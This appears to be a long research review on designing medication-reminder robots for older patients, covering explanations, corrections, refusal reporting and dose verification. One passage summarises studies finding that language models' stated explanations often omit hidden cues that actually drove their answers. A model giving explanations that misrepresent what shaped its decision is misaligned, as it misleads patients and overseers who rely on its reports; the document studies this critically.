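| Changes to the prescription | They can't arrive, so the robot shows the date of the last update |

The case in the last row is the most dangerous. A robot that reliably follows an old schedule may remind a patient to take a medicine her doctor stopped three days ago. Each medicine's entry in the stored schedule should therefore have an expiry date set by a clinician. After that date, the robot should stop naming a dose and ask the patient or carer to confirm the current prescription. The time before expiry can be long for a tablet whose dose hasn't changed in ten years, but even a day may be too long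 for a blood thinner whose dose changes often.

A supplier may also shut down a cloud service permanently or replace the language model with a newer one. If the model controlled the robot's medication behaviour, the manufacturer has to build and check that behaviour again. If the model only translated the patient's speech for the decision core, the schedule, doses and permissions stay the same. The manufacturer still has to find another model and test whether it distinguishes "I've taken it" from "I'll take it", but the patient can keep using the buttons in the meantime.

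## Explaining a reminder or suggestion to the patient

A decision core with readable rules can supply the true reason for a reminder. The manufacturer still has to decide how much of that reason to give the patient, when to give it and in what words. The user levels of IEEE 7001 leave these choices open.

### Content, timing and form

Bettosi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating Complex Decisions in Robot-Assisted Therapy*, divide the problem into what a robot should explain, to whom, when and how. For a medication reminder, the "what" comes down to four pieces of information:

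| Information | Example for the morning tablet | When it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | One blood-pressure tablet each morning, before ten | At every reminder |
| Its source | Dr Shah prescribed it on 3 June | When someone doubts the rule |
| The last change | Your daughter moved the reminder from nine to eight on Sunday | When someone remembers a different time |
| Certainty | I have no note of a dose today, but I may have missed your answer | Before the patient swallows anything |

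Patients would soon stop listening to a robot that recited the rule, the certainty, the source and the last change at every reminder. The robot should say the rule and the certainty aloud because they affect what the patient should do now. The source and the last change can stay on the screen until someone asks, but the robot should mention a recent change unprompted. A home assistant may also have several true explanations for the same reminder, each from a different source. Mathur, Mynatt and Zubatiy (2024), in *Categorizing Sources of Information for Explanations in Conversational AI Systems*, argue that the most suitable source depends on the task and on how the listener thinks the system works.

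Suppose the robot reminds the patient at 8.00, can't make out her answer and reminds her again at 8.20. She asks why. A poor explanation would be: "Your antihypertensive dose is outstanding, so the reminder schedule has moved to its second stage. Taking it on time lowers your risk of a stroke. Please take one tablet now."

The worst word in the reminder is "outstanding", because it implies that the patient missed a dose when the robot doesn't know whether she took it. The stroke warning makes her more likely to obey but doesn't explain why the robot is asking again.

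A better explanation would be: "I'm asking again because I have no record of you taking your blood-pressure tablet this morning. I may have missed it. Please look in today's compartment before you take anything." This tells the patient that the robot's record may be wrong and directs her to the pill box, which doesn't depend on her memory or the robot's hearing. An empty compartment doesn't prove that she swallowed the tablet, but is a good reason not to take another.

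Many designs give a reason only when the user asks for one. The reason has to be part of the reminder for someone like Ida, the Danish resident who couldn't tell why her robot was playing music. Bettosi and colleagues also suggest explaining at other moments, such as a failure or a change in the treatment.

It makes sense to give an explanation both aloud and on screen, so that the patient can reread it. Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, slowed their assistant's synthetic voice by 10 per cent for older listeners and left a transcript on the screen. They avoided a much slower voice because it can sound patronising. Visitors can overhear speech, so when one is present the robot might say "your morning tablet" and show the name of the medicine only on the screen.

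One experiment tested what evidence an explanation should cite. Researchers showed 140 Americans, with an average age of 66, storyboards in which a voice assistant gives an older man called Arthur reminders and emergency alerts. The assistant explained each one by citing either something Arthur had said earlier or what sensors were detecting at that moment. Each participant heard the explanations in one of four tones: warm, blunt, energetic or reserved. On five-point scales, the sensor-based explanations scored slightly higher for satisfaction (by 0.18), reliance (0.17) and trust (0.10), and were especially helpful in emergencies. The warm tone scored higher than the blunt one on six of seven measures, including trust and reliance, but participants did not rate the warm assistant as more intelligent.

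That last result is a little worrying for a medication robot. The warm and blunt versions cited the same facts, so any extra reliance came from the tone. The researchers measured reliance by questionnaire and could not observe whether participants relied on the assistant when they should have. The routine reminders also concerned low-risk matters such as meals and errands, while a reminder to take a tablet carries a risk somewhere between those and a fire alarm.

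Citing sensor evidence can also make patients uncomfortable about being monitored. *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a year of work with 28 people aged 70 to 94, who readily accepted reminders but were wary of monitoring. "The drawer sensor shows that you haven't opened your pill drawer" gives the patient a specific reason that she can check, but it also tells her that the robot is monitoring her drawers. Participants in the storyboard study may have minded this less because the sensors were in Arthur's home rather than their own. A robot that uses a sensor should still say so, and designers who are uncomfortable with that disclosure might reconsider using the sensor.

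### When the robot contradicts the patient's memory

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a robot and a patient disagree about the time of a dose. The Uppsala University researchers recruited 187 people online and analysed the answers of 176, whose average age was 41. Each watched one of four videos of a Furhat robot, a talking head with an animated face, filmed from the viewpoint of a fictional user. The user comes home from a mindfulness session and asks the robot to record it. The robot does so, then says it is 4 pm and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers the medication being due at 5 pm.

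The robot stated its information without explaining it in the low-transparency videos, but answered the user's doubts with details from its records in the high-transparency ones. It mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account, and said the latest schedule showed 4 pm. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. The sociable version greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, and showed empathy and human-like gestures.

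Participants then said what they would do in the user's place. Of the 176, 113 would follow the robot and take the medication at 4 pm, 53 would take it at 5 pm, and ten chose neither. Among the 166 who chose one of the two times, 68 per cent followed the robot. With an explanation, 52 of 83 followed it (63 per cent), compared with 61 of 83 without one (73 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant. Sociability made no significant difference to the choice, and neither factor significantly affected ratings of trust.

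Explanations may still affect what people do. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 25 percentage points fewer people following the robot to 3 points more. A study of this size could easily miss a real reduction of ten points.

The explanation did change whom people blamed. Participants named the most likely cause of the disagreement, and the researchers grouped their answers. The table gives the four most common groups, with the share in each who chose 4 pm:

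| Most likely cause | Low transparency | High transparency | Followed the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for example through a memory error | 50% | 22% | 87% (55 of 63) |
| The robot | 20% | 19% | 46% (16 of 35) |
| Someone else changed the information | 5% | 35% | 34% (12 of 35) |
| A clock change | 13% | 6% | 63% (10 of 16) |

The shift away from self-blame could be valuable, since a patient who assumes her memory is at fault has little reason to check for a wrong entry. But the robot had just mentioned a shared family account, so some participants may have repeated the cause it suggested. If the robot's records were wrong, the same explanation could have led them to blame an innocent relative.

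Wang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to overtrust the robot, citing the majority who followed it and those who did so despite suspecting a malfunction or someone else's edit. The majority's choice is weak evidence of overtrust because the scenario doesn't specify which time was right. If a doctor had moved the dose to 4 pm, the people who followed the robot chose correctly. Participants were also comparing a stored schedule with the memory of a stranger in a video rather than their own, and preferring the schedule is not obviously unreasonable.

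The 70 people who blamed the robot or another person's edit are better evidence, since 28 of them still chose 4 pm. But participants gave their decision before the cause, so some may have thought of a malfunction only after choosing. The researchers also counted updated settings as a robot-related cause, though an update is not necessarily a mistake. The listed answers did not include checking the packet or ringing a pharmacist, which a cautious person might do at home.

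The study therefore shows that many people side with a robot in a dispute when they have nothing at stake. It does not measure over-reliance, which means following the robot when the available evidence doesn't warrant it. To measure that, researchers would need to establish the right time to take the tablets, show participants evidence such as the label on the packet, and count how many follow the robot when it contradicts that evidence. Patients who face a real robot and swallow real tablets may also behave differently from people watching a video.

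Even so, a manufacturer shouldn't rely on an explanation to stop a patient from following a wrong schedule. When the patient disputes a time, the robot could withdraw its instruction: "You remember five, but my schedule has four. Please check the label or ring the pharmacy before you take it." The shared account in the video also raises the question of who should be allowed to edit a schedule.

### Explaining what went wrong

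When a robot fails at a task, it has to give the patient enough information to help it. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) reports an early experiment on how much information that takes. The researchers analysed answers from 70 non-experts who watched a simulated robot fail to carry objects, such as a milk carton, from a table to a kitchen counter. Everyone first saw six failures without an explanation. They then saw twelve more, with one of four kinds of explanation or none, and had to identify the cause of each failure and a remedy.

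The shortest explanation gave only the failed action, such as that the robot could not find the object. The fullest added the robot's last successful action and the cause of the failure, for instance that it had finished scanning but could not find the object because something hid it from view. Participants who were told the cause improved significantly more at identifying failures than those who were told only the failed action or given no explanation. Being told the last successful action also helped more than no explanation. The fullest version worked best overall and was especially useful for internal faults that were not visible in the pictures. Each group had only 13 to 15 people, so the ranking of the four versions is less certain than the benefit of giving a cause.

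When a robot can't make out a patient's answer, it can simply say "I didn't understand you", or it can explain why: "I heard you answer, but the television was too loud for me to make out the words." The longer explanation gives the patient the cause and makes the remedy obvious. The robot can give it only if it can tell whether the problem is a loud television or a quiet patient, and current speech recognisers are poor at separating speech from other sounds.

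Das and colleagues also trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation. In an office absent from its training data, its text was exactly right 82 per cent of the time on average. In a second study, 41 participants did about as well with the network's explanations as with handwritten ones. However, the researchers had trained ten versions and chosen the one that did best on the same office failures they then showed participants, which inflates the result. If a medication robot gave the wrong cause in nearly one case in five, the patient might turn down the television when the real fault was a broken microphone.

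Later experiments have mostly measured trust. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate that declined to help them immediately. Trust fell by about the same amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better with an explanation. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), which used construction-style tasks, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failure. Ninety per cent of users were willing to try again after one failure, but only 63 per cent after two. Patients may therefore be unwilling to keep using a reminder robot that mishears them twice in its first week.

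Trust can also recover without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. After a failure, videos of successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability. Earlier research cited in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025) found that explanations repair trust better in people who already have a positive attitude to robots.

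Restoring trust is a doubtful goal for a medication robot unless the fault has been fixed. If the speech recogniser still can't understand the patient, an explanation that restores her trust exposes her to the same error again. Telling her to press the "taken" button on the screen from now on would be more useful. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions* recommends showing users the robot's evidence and confidence and letting them verify the result. But a confidence percentage would mean little to many patients, and a recogniser can assign high confidence to words that nobody said. It would be better to show the patient the words the robot recognised.

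### Telling patients what the robot can understand

Patients can avoid some failures if they know beforehand how to talk to the robot. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, recruited 120 people to order food from ARI, a humanoid robot, in a mock restaurant and analysed the results of 113. Each person visited three times and always met the same version of the robot. The baseline version apologised when it failed to understand and asked again. A reactive version also told the guest what it had heard and what kind of answer it expected. A proactive version began by describing what it could do, warning that it might misunderstand and asking guests to repeat themselves if that happened.

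After the first visit, guests rated the proactive robot higher than the baseline for enjoyment (3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.34) and willingness to use it again (4.00, compared with 3.48). The paper's test statistic for willingness is too small to be significant, although the averages and their spread support a difference. Ratings for ease of use and trust did not differ significantly, and the reactive robot did not differ significantly from the baseline on any of these measures.

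In a random sample of ten interactions per version, the baseline robot missed the beginning of what a guest said eight times because the guest had started speaking too early. This happened twice with the reactive robot and never with the proactive one. If a patient says "I haven't taken it" too early, the robot might hear only "taken it". When the robot heard nothing, guests repeated themselves with the proactive version but tended to wait in confusion with the baseline. One-word answers made up 8 per cent of what guests said to the proactive robot and 11 per cent of what they said to the baseline. The lower share may help speech recognition, since single words can be hard to recognise.

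The guests were 30 years old on average, and the researchers excluded people with severe hearing or speech impairments. The paper's sample introduction for the proactive robot is about 60 words long, which is far too long for a reminder the patient hears three times a day. A medication robot could say, "After the beep, please tell me whether you've taken it, or press a button." It would give this instruction every time to a patient who forgets it and only during the first week to others.

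The reactive method suits a medication robot better than its ratings suggest, if the robot doesn't wait to detect a problem before checking what it heard. When the speech recogniser mishears "haven't" as "have" with high confidence, nothing triggers a correction. The robot should therefore read back every report of a dose: "I heard that you've taken your tablet. Is that right?" It should check less often when a remark doesn't affect the record. When one restaurant guest asked the robot to be quick, the speech recogniser produced "find 500", and the robot asked the guest to clarify those words.

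### Adapting to what the patient remembers

A patient who has heard the same explanation twenty times may stop listening to it. Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions*, designed a system that shortens explanations of things the user probably knows. After each explanation, a language model lists what the user has learned, and the system stores every item with its date. When the user asks another question, the system looks for related items and estimates the probability that the user still remembers each one:

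P = e^(−λt)

Here t is the time since the system last updated the item, and λ sets how quickly the user forgets. For illustration, with λ = 0.1 per day, the probability is 50 per cent after a week and 5 per cent after 30 days. With λ = 0.5, it is 61 per cent after one day and 3 per cent after a week. The researchers suggest adjusting λ for different types of user, such as elderly people.

One study tested a system that shortens explanations of familiar topics, using simulated questions to two robots, one that patrols a rehabilitation unit and one that helps in a kitchen. The best design writes a full explanation, uses it to search the user's memory record, and shortens it only if the search finds something related. With a moderately strict search, this design cut explanations of familiar topics by 39 per cent after a week and 26 per cent after a month, and those of unfamiliar topics by only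 3 and 4 per cent. A simpler design, which gave the whole memory record to the model in a single step, shortened explanations of unfamiliar topics by 65 per cent after a week, so it left out details that the user had never heard.

Each of these figures is an average over 140 simulated runs with no real users. The best design also found only about half of the relevant items in the user's record. This error is fairly harmless because the user then hears a longer explanation than necessary.

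Overestimating a patient's memory is much more dangerous than underestimating it, because leaving out "look in today's compartment" could contribute to a double dose, while repeating it takes only a few seconds. A person with dementia may forget an explanation within minutes, or remember an old routine but forget last week's change to it, so a single value of λ can't describe their memory. For such patients, the robot should treat the safety part of every explanation as new and word it the same way each time so that it may become familiar.

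The explanation should also leave out references to earlier conversations. Gebellí and colleagues instruct their model to mention an earlier explanation if several weeks have passed since it was given. "As I told you last month" may help a nurse, but it reminds a patient with memory loss of her condition. Her daughter could receive the longer version on a phone, with the source of the rule and the last change, and shortening the explanation would be less risky there.

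### Explanations written by a language model

The simplest way to get an explanation from a robot run by a language model is to ask the model. Suppose the robot reminds a patient again because its speech recogniser transcribed a cough as "later". When she asks why, it might reply that she hadn't confirmed her dose. The reply is sensible, but she has no way to tell that it leaves out the transcription error.

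*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a plausible reason is evidence only that a model can produce plausible reasons. Human explanations have the same weakness. The paper cites research in which experimenters secretly manipulated the outcomes of people's choices, and people still gave convincing reasons for them. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to how that process worked.

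Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the decision. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answer, and then look for the hint in the model's stated reasoning. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several such studies. Models' answers often depended on hidden cues that their explanations left out, and later reasoning models' explanations also seldom included hints that had clearly influenced their answers. A medication robot could have the same problem if a patient's confident tone ("It's fine to skip it today, isn't it?") sways the model but its explanation mentions only the schedule.

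*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defends these explanations with a different test. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts what the model will do when a detail of the question changes. The paper finds that explanations improve these predictions, so they must contain some information about the model's behaviour.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation can make a model more predictable on average and still omit the deciding factor in a particular decision. Such an explanation may help a carer who wants a general idea of how the robot treats late doses, but a nurse who needs to know why the robot gave a second reminder at 8.20 this morning can't rely on it. *From Plausible to Actionable* also questions whether existing tests suit language models at all. A model may answer the same question differently on two occasions,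 so a single run is weak evidence, and small changes of wording can alter the answer for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The paper adds that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions worse, which is a good reason not to have one model decide and explain in the same reply.

The paper's remedy is to separate making a decision from explaining it, which a rule-based core does naturally. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025) computes explanations from a robot's behaviour tree, a structure of conditions and actions that determines what the robot does next. A similar method works for reminders. For example, the core might give a second reminder at 8.20 if it has no record of a dose and no request to wait. If the patient asks why it didn't wait until nine, the program changes "no request to wait" to "wait until nine" and runs the rules again.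 This time there is no reminder at 8.20, so the robot can truthfully say, "I had no note that you wanted to wait."

A language model can make such an answer sound more natural. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) describes systems that supply a model with a robot's logs, behaviour trees or structured knowledge. But the behaviour-tree paper warns that the model's wording may not match the robot's reasoning. It also cites a user study in which people found generated explanations less understandable and less trustworthy than template-based ones.

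Templates are therefore the better choice for most reminders, because there are only a few reasons for a reminder and a pharmacist could approve a sentence for each in an afternoon. If the manufacturer uses a language model to word the reminders, a program should check each sentence against the event log before the robot speaks, and use the template if the sentence doesn't match the log. The templates need testing too, since the Explanation Synthesizer in the Tufts design also built its answers from stored facts and still gave a poor reason for moving a pill.

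An explanation drawn from the robot's log can correctly state why the robot acted even when the log is wrong. If the patient said "after breakfast" but the speech recogniser missed it, "I had no note that you wanted to wait" accurately explains the robot's decision, even though she had asked to wait. The explanation at least shows her what the log got wrong, so she can answer, "But I told you I'd have it after breakfast."

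## Letting patients and carers correct the robot

A patient who answers a medication reminder with "But I told you I'd have it after breakfast" wants the robot to change its plan. The robot can safely do so on her word, because her prescription allows the delay. If she says her doctor has doubled the dose, the robot needs better evidence. A robot that accepts corrections therefore needs rules about who may change which instructions.

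### Who may change what

The manufacturer can write these rules into the specification before the robot enters a home. For a robot that gives reminders, they could look like this:

| Correction | Who may make it | Check | What the robot does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misheard word ("I said *haven't*") | Whoever spoke | Read the sentence back | Reverses anything it did because of the misheard word |
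| Preferred time | The patient, or a carer she has chosen | Does the new time respect the prescription? | Keeps the old time |
| Intake record | The patient, or a carer who saw the dose | Which dose, which day, what evidence? | Marks the dose "unknown" and doesn't tell her to take it |
| Refusal | The patient | Does she know which medicine she is refusing? | Stops pressing her and follows the alert rule she agreed to |
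| Changed dose | The clinician | Confirmation from the clinician's own account | Keeps the recorded dose on file, but asks her to ring the pharmacy before she takes anything |
| Another person's edit | The patient for preferences, the clinician for constraints | Who made the edit, and did they have permission? | Shows both versions and uses the last confirmed one |

The last column matters because some corrections take hours to confirm. If a patient says at eight in the morning that her doctor has halved her dose, the surgery may not confirm it until the afternoon. Until then, the robot shouldn't simply repeat the dose on file, which could be twice what she should take. It also shouldn't adopt the new dose on her word alone, as a language model might if she insisted.

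The table applies to patients who can make their own decisions. If a patient can't because of dementia, a legal representative may have to choose preferences for her, though she should still be able to report or refuse a dose.

Leaving the dose to a clinician also fits the conclusion of *The ethics of robotic caregivers* (Etzioni and Etzioni, 2018) that many ethical concerns about AI caregivers don't arise when the AI works as a partner to human carers rather than as a substitute for them.

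Older people seem to want a similar division. In *Older Adults’ Medication Management in the Home*, Prakash, Beer and colleagues studied 12 people aged 68 to 79 who lived independently and took five medicines on average. In a laboratory furnished like a home, the PR2, a human-sized robot with two arms, drove up to each participant and handed over a medicine bottle. Before and after the visit, participants rated who should help them with various tasks, from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). After the visit, they significantly preferred a robot for reminding them to take medicine, and a human for deciding which medicine to take and for help with taking it. They had no clear preference between the two for fetching medicines or looking up information.

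Participants were told in the questionnaire to assume that the robot could do each task as well as a person, so their preference for a human may not be only about competence. In the interviews, however, several asked how a robot would know which medicine was the right one, although they had not seen it make a mistake. All 12 wanted it to bring the whole bottle instead of a single pill. One explained that the bottle would make it possible to think, "Oh yeah, this is my high cholesterol medicine." A patient who can read the label can catch the robot's error before swallowing anything.

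Participants disagreed about how insistent a reminder should be. Half wanted a very insistent robot, and one said, "I would want the robot to stand right there until I took the medication." Others preferred a friendly reminder. Patients should therefore be able to set and change how insistent the robot is. The study had only 12 participants and measured attitudes after one short demonstration, so it can't show whether the people who asked for an insistent robot would still want one after a month.

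Carers may want more control than patients are willing to give them. For *Exploring the Potential of Social Robots in Supporting Home Medication Management*, Ahmad, Fuentes Toro and colleagues interviewed ten older adults and held workshops with ten family carers and eight doctors and nurses. The carers wanted the robot to track how much medicine the patient took and to alert them to late doses. One suggested that it contact the hospital and the family if a patient missed her medicine for more than two days. The older adults worried about surveillance, and one compared the robot to round-the-clock CCTV. The older people who worked with Ostrowski and colleagues were similarly reluctant to have a robot share sensitive information. A carer who is allowed to change the reminder time should therefore not automatically be able to read the full record of what the patient has taken.

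### When the patient refuses

A two-day rule treats every medicine alike, although missing a vitamin for two days is usually harmless and missing a blood thinner may not be. Computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built a robot that takes this difference into account. A robot might need this capacity because, as Misselhorn (2024) explains in *Machine Ethics in Care*, care systems have to make some moral decisions themselves if they are to let people stay at home without constant human supervision. One such decision is whether to report a refusal at ten in the evening.

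The Andersons' robot, described in Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, is a Nao, the same small humanoid the Tufts researchers used. It finds the patient, brings the medicine, gives the reminder and, if necessary, emails an overseer, who would normally be a doctor. The doctor first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause and how long that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the medicine's greatest benefit and how long that benefit would take to be lost.

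From these entries, the robot calculates how far each possible action fulfils or violates its duties to prevent harm, benefit the patient and respect her autonomy. Reminding her too often or alerting the doctor too early violates her autonomy. The balance between these duties shifts as the hours pass, so the robot may accept a refusal at first and report it later.

The Andersons used a learning program to derive the rule for weighing the duties. The program learned from cases in which ethicists agreed on the right decision, and the researchers then built the finished rule into the robot. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a patient's decision if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect her welfare.

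Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a formal version of the rule. Each action receives a score for each duty, positive if it fulfils the duty and negative if it violates it. The scores run from −1 to +1 for harm and autonomy and from −2 to +2 for benefit. The program subtracts the scores for staying silent from those for notifying the overseer. The robot notifies if at least one of these conditions holds:

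- The difference for preventing harm is at least 1.
- The difference for benefit is at least 3.
- The differences are at least −1 for harm, −3 for benefit and −1 for autonomy.

Suppose a patient refuses a tablet that would only make her a little more comfortable. The scores might be:

| Duty | Notify | Stay silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Benefit the patient | +1 | −1 | 2 |
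| Respect autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |

The first two conditions fail because the differences are too small, and the third fails because notifying the doctor would reduce the patient's autonomy too much, so the robot stays silent. If missing the tablet would harm her, notifying would score +1 for harm and staying silent would score −1. The difference would be 2, and the robot would notify the doctor however much that reduced her autonomy.

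A clinician can check such a rule line by line and may find something to change. For example, the third condition, read literally, holds even when notifying and staying silent score the same on every duty, so a tie counts in favour of reporting her. Many patients would want a tie to count in favour of staying silent.

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, raise two main objections to training the rule on ethicists' judgements. First, moral intuitions can change with irrelevant details of a situation, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists have better intuitions than other people. The research they cite mostly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence. Second, they ask what the robot should do when ethicists disagree. The Andersons answer that machines shouldn't make such decisions alone. Hooker and Kim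 reply that not choosing is also a choice, and a robot that does nothing about a refusal has in effect chosen to stay silent.

Hooker and Kim's second objection is that the Andersons misunderstand autonomy. They argue that telling a doctor about a refusal doesn't by itself violate the patient's autonomy, because it doesn't prevent her from doing anything. It could if the report led to a restriction she hadn't agreed to beforehand, such as the loss of a privilege in a care home. They therefore propose that the robot report a missed dose only if the patient has given informed consent to such reports. Staff should discuss this with her instead of handing her a pile of forms, and she needs a realistic alternative to saying yes.

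Hooker and Kim's definition of autonomy seems too narrow for a home. A patient may reasonably object to reports about her even if they don't restrict her, as the comparison with CCTV suggests. But Hooker and Kim's consent rule deals with that objection too, and it combines well with the Andersons' approach. When the robot arrives, the patient and her doctor could agree whom it may alert about each medicine and how long it should wait before doing so. They might choose a short wait for a blood thinner and no alert for a vitamin.

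Neither proposal solves the problem of recognising a refusal. "I'm not having that on an empty stomach" is a request to wait, and "I'm not having that, it makes me dizzy" may describe a side effect. *Robot Be Good* also assumes a competent adult, whereas the version of the rule that Hooker and Kim quote allows a challenge only if the patient's decision "isn't fully autonomous". A competent patient who understands the risk is entitled to refuse her tablet, but one who refuses because she thinks the robot is offering her husband's medicine needs an explanation first.

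The robot should ask for the reason once and pass it on in the patient's own words. Spagnolli, Cenzato and Gamberini (2023), in *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps*, warn that patients may carry over expectations from visits to the doctor, where describing a symptom usually leads to a diagnosis and advice. If the robot answers "it makes me dizzy" with "Oh, I see", the patient may believe it has judged the symptom harmless. The robot can avoid giving this impression by saying, "I can't tell whether the tablet is causing that. Shall I let your nurse know?"

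### From an objection to a changed record

For other corrections, the robot can follow a fixed nine-step procedure. In one example, the robot tells a patient at four in the afternoon that it is time for her cholesterol tablet. Her prescription allows any time from three to eight, and her daughter chose four. The patient replies, "No, I take that one at five." In a second example, the robot reminds her at eight in the morning to take her blood-pressure tablet, and she replies, "I have already taken it."

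| Step | "No, I take that one at five" | "I have already taken it" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the correction | She says "no" and names a time that differs from the schedule | Her answer contradicts the empty intake record |
| 2. Restate it | "You take your cholesterol tablet at five?" | "You've taken this morning's blood-pressure tablet?" |
| 3. Identify what it changes | The reminder time for one medicine, not the dose | Today's entry, not the schedule |
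| 4. Check permission and constraints | She may choose the time, and five is between three and eight | She may report her own dose, and the record shows no other dose today |
| 5. Confirm | "Shall I remind you at five every day, or just today?" | "Is this morning's compartment empty?" |
| 6. Apply | Saves the new time and cancels the old reminder | Saves "taken, on the patient's word" and cancels the next reminder |
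| 7. Show the result | The screen shows the tablet beside 5 pm | The screen shows a tick and the words "You told me at 8.01" |
| 8. Allow undo | A "Back to four" button | A "That's wrong" button that sets the entry to "unknown" |
| 9. Notify those affected | The daughter gets a message that her mother has changed the time | The robot withdraws any missed-dose alert it has sent |

The program carries out several of the nine steps within a fraction of a second, so the patient doesn't have to sit through them all. When the meaning is obvious, the robot can restate and confirm in one question, such as "Cholesterol tablet at five every day, is that right?"

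Recognising a correction is harder than it looks, because "No" may be meant for the robot or for someone on the telephone, and a patient may correct the robot without saying no at all ("But it's only four"). Developers may also prepare a robot better for new instructions than for corrections. *Medication adherence management for in-home geriatric care with a companion robot* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that lets patients and carers set reminders by voice. Three graduate students wrote sentences to train and test the component that recognises what a speaker wants. The training set contained 59 requests for a new reminder but only 13 requests to modify one, the fewest for any of the 13 kinds of request.

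That component classified 51 of 52 test sentences correctly, or 98 per cent. With so few sentences, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 90 to almost 100 per cent, and only four of the sentences were requests to modify a reminder. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the system would understand a correction such as "No, I take that one at five".

Doctors also restate patients' answers. According to Spagnolli and colleagues, a doctor often ends a series of questions by turning the patient's answers into a statement and checking whether it is right. Doctors sometimes rephrase the answer in professional terms. A robot should stay close to the patient's own words but replace "that one" and "it" with the name of the medicine, since those words are the most likely to be misunderstood.

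The robot should check permission and constraints before it asks a patient to confirm a change, or she may agree to one that it then refuses to make. If she asks for nine in the evening, which is outside her prescription, the robot could say, "Your prescription says by eight. Would seven suit you, or shall I ask the pharmacist about nine?"

If she doesn't answer, the robot must not treat her silence as agreement. In the first example, it keeps four o'clock in the schedule but can repeat today's reminder at five, which the prescription allows. In the second, it marks the dose "unknown" and asks her to check the pill box.

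Undo needs care because the patient may already have taken the tablet when the robot reverses an entry. If she presses "That's wrong" at half past nine and the robot simply restores the earlier state, the record will be empty and the robot will tell her to take her tablet before ten. But she may have taken it at seven and pressed the button only because the screen says eight. Setting the entry to "unknown" makes the robot ask her before it gives any instruction. The first example has a milder version of the same problem. If, at half past four, she changes the reminder time back to four, the reminder is already overdue, and the robot has to ask whether she has taken the tablet in the meantime.

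### Finding out whether the patient took the dose

The accuracy of the robot's record of a dose depends on the evidence for it. The patient's own word is the easiest evidence to collect, and asking for it may also improve adherence. Spagnolli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which adherence improved by 23 per cent when patients had to reply to a reminder, compared with 4 per cent when they did not. But the patient may be thinking of yesterday's tablet, or say yes to end the reminders, and the speech recogniser may mishear her. The robot should acknowledge her answer with a neutral "okay", because praising every yes gives her a small reason to say yes when she isn't sure.

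A smart pillbox records when someone removes tablets and how many, but Liang and colleagues point out in their review of earlier devices that it can't detect whether the patient swallowed them. People with stiff or weak hands also find it difficult to load each tablet into its own compartment, and a loading mistake makes every later reading misleading.

Some wearable devices are designed to detect when someone takes medicine. One approach uses a smartwatch's motion sensor to recognise the hand movements, but Liang and colleagues consider this too inaccurate to confirm a dose. A watch with a built-in camera recognised medication-taking with 92.7 per cent accuracy, but it couldn't ensure that the wearer took the right medicine in the right dose. A necklace can detect whether its wearer has taken a pill, but only if the capsule carries a label that the necklace can read, which ordinary tablets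 from the pharmacy don't have.

Liang and colleagues' tabletop robot asks about the dose and looks at the tablets through its camera. If the patient is in another room, a small device on her chest relays the conversation and pictures to the robot. The researchers trained the recognition program on 13 common medicines and tested it on 171 images showing 250 items. On average across the medicines, 98.3 per cent of its identifications were correct, and it found 98.5 per cent of the medicines in the pictures.

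These results are good, but they only measure whether the program recognises a medicine in a picture. The 35 people who tried the system first picked up the wrong medicine or dose on purpose, corrected themselves when the robot pointed it out, and then mimed taking it. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the robot would record a dose as taken when the patient had put it back down. Most recognition errors involved medicines of similar shape or colour, which patients are also likely to confuse. If each medicine has a 98.5 per cent chance of recognition and errors are independent, the program would recognise all of a patient's five medicines about 93 per cent of the time (0.985^5).

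The camera was also hard for participants to use, and only 11 of them were over 50. One older woman's hand shook so much that it impaired recognition. Others got tired of holding up the medicine, and many had trouble getting it into view of the camera on their chest. Liang and colleagues suggest that when recognition is uncertain, the robot could send a photo to a carer and ask the patient to check the medicine again. Carers can already correct the intake record through a chat app.

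Using two kinds of evidence reduces false entries, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the robot asks a patient on 100 mornings whether she has taken her tablet. On 80 of them she has, and says so. On the other 20 she hasn't, but she mistakenly says yes on five of them. A record based only on her answers would contain five false doses. Suppose the robot also checks a pillbox, which registers an opened compartment on one in ten of the mornings when she hasn't taken the tablet. If the two errors are independent, a false dose would pass both checks only about once in 200 mornings (5 × 0.1 = 0.5 per 100).

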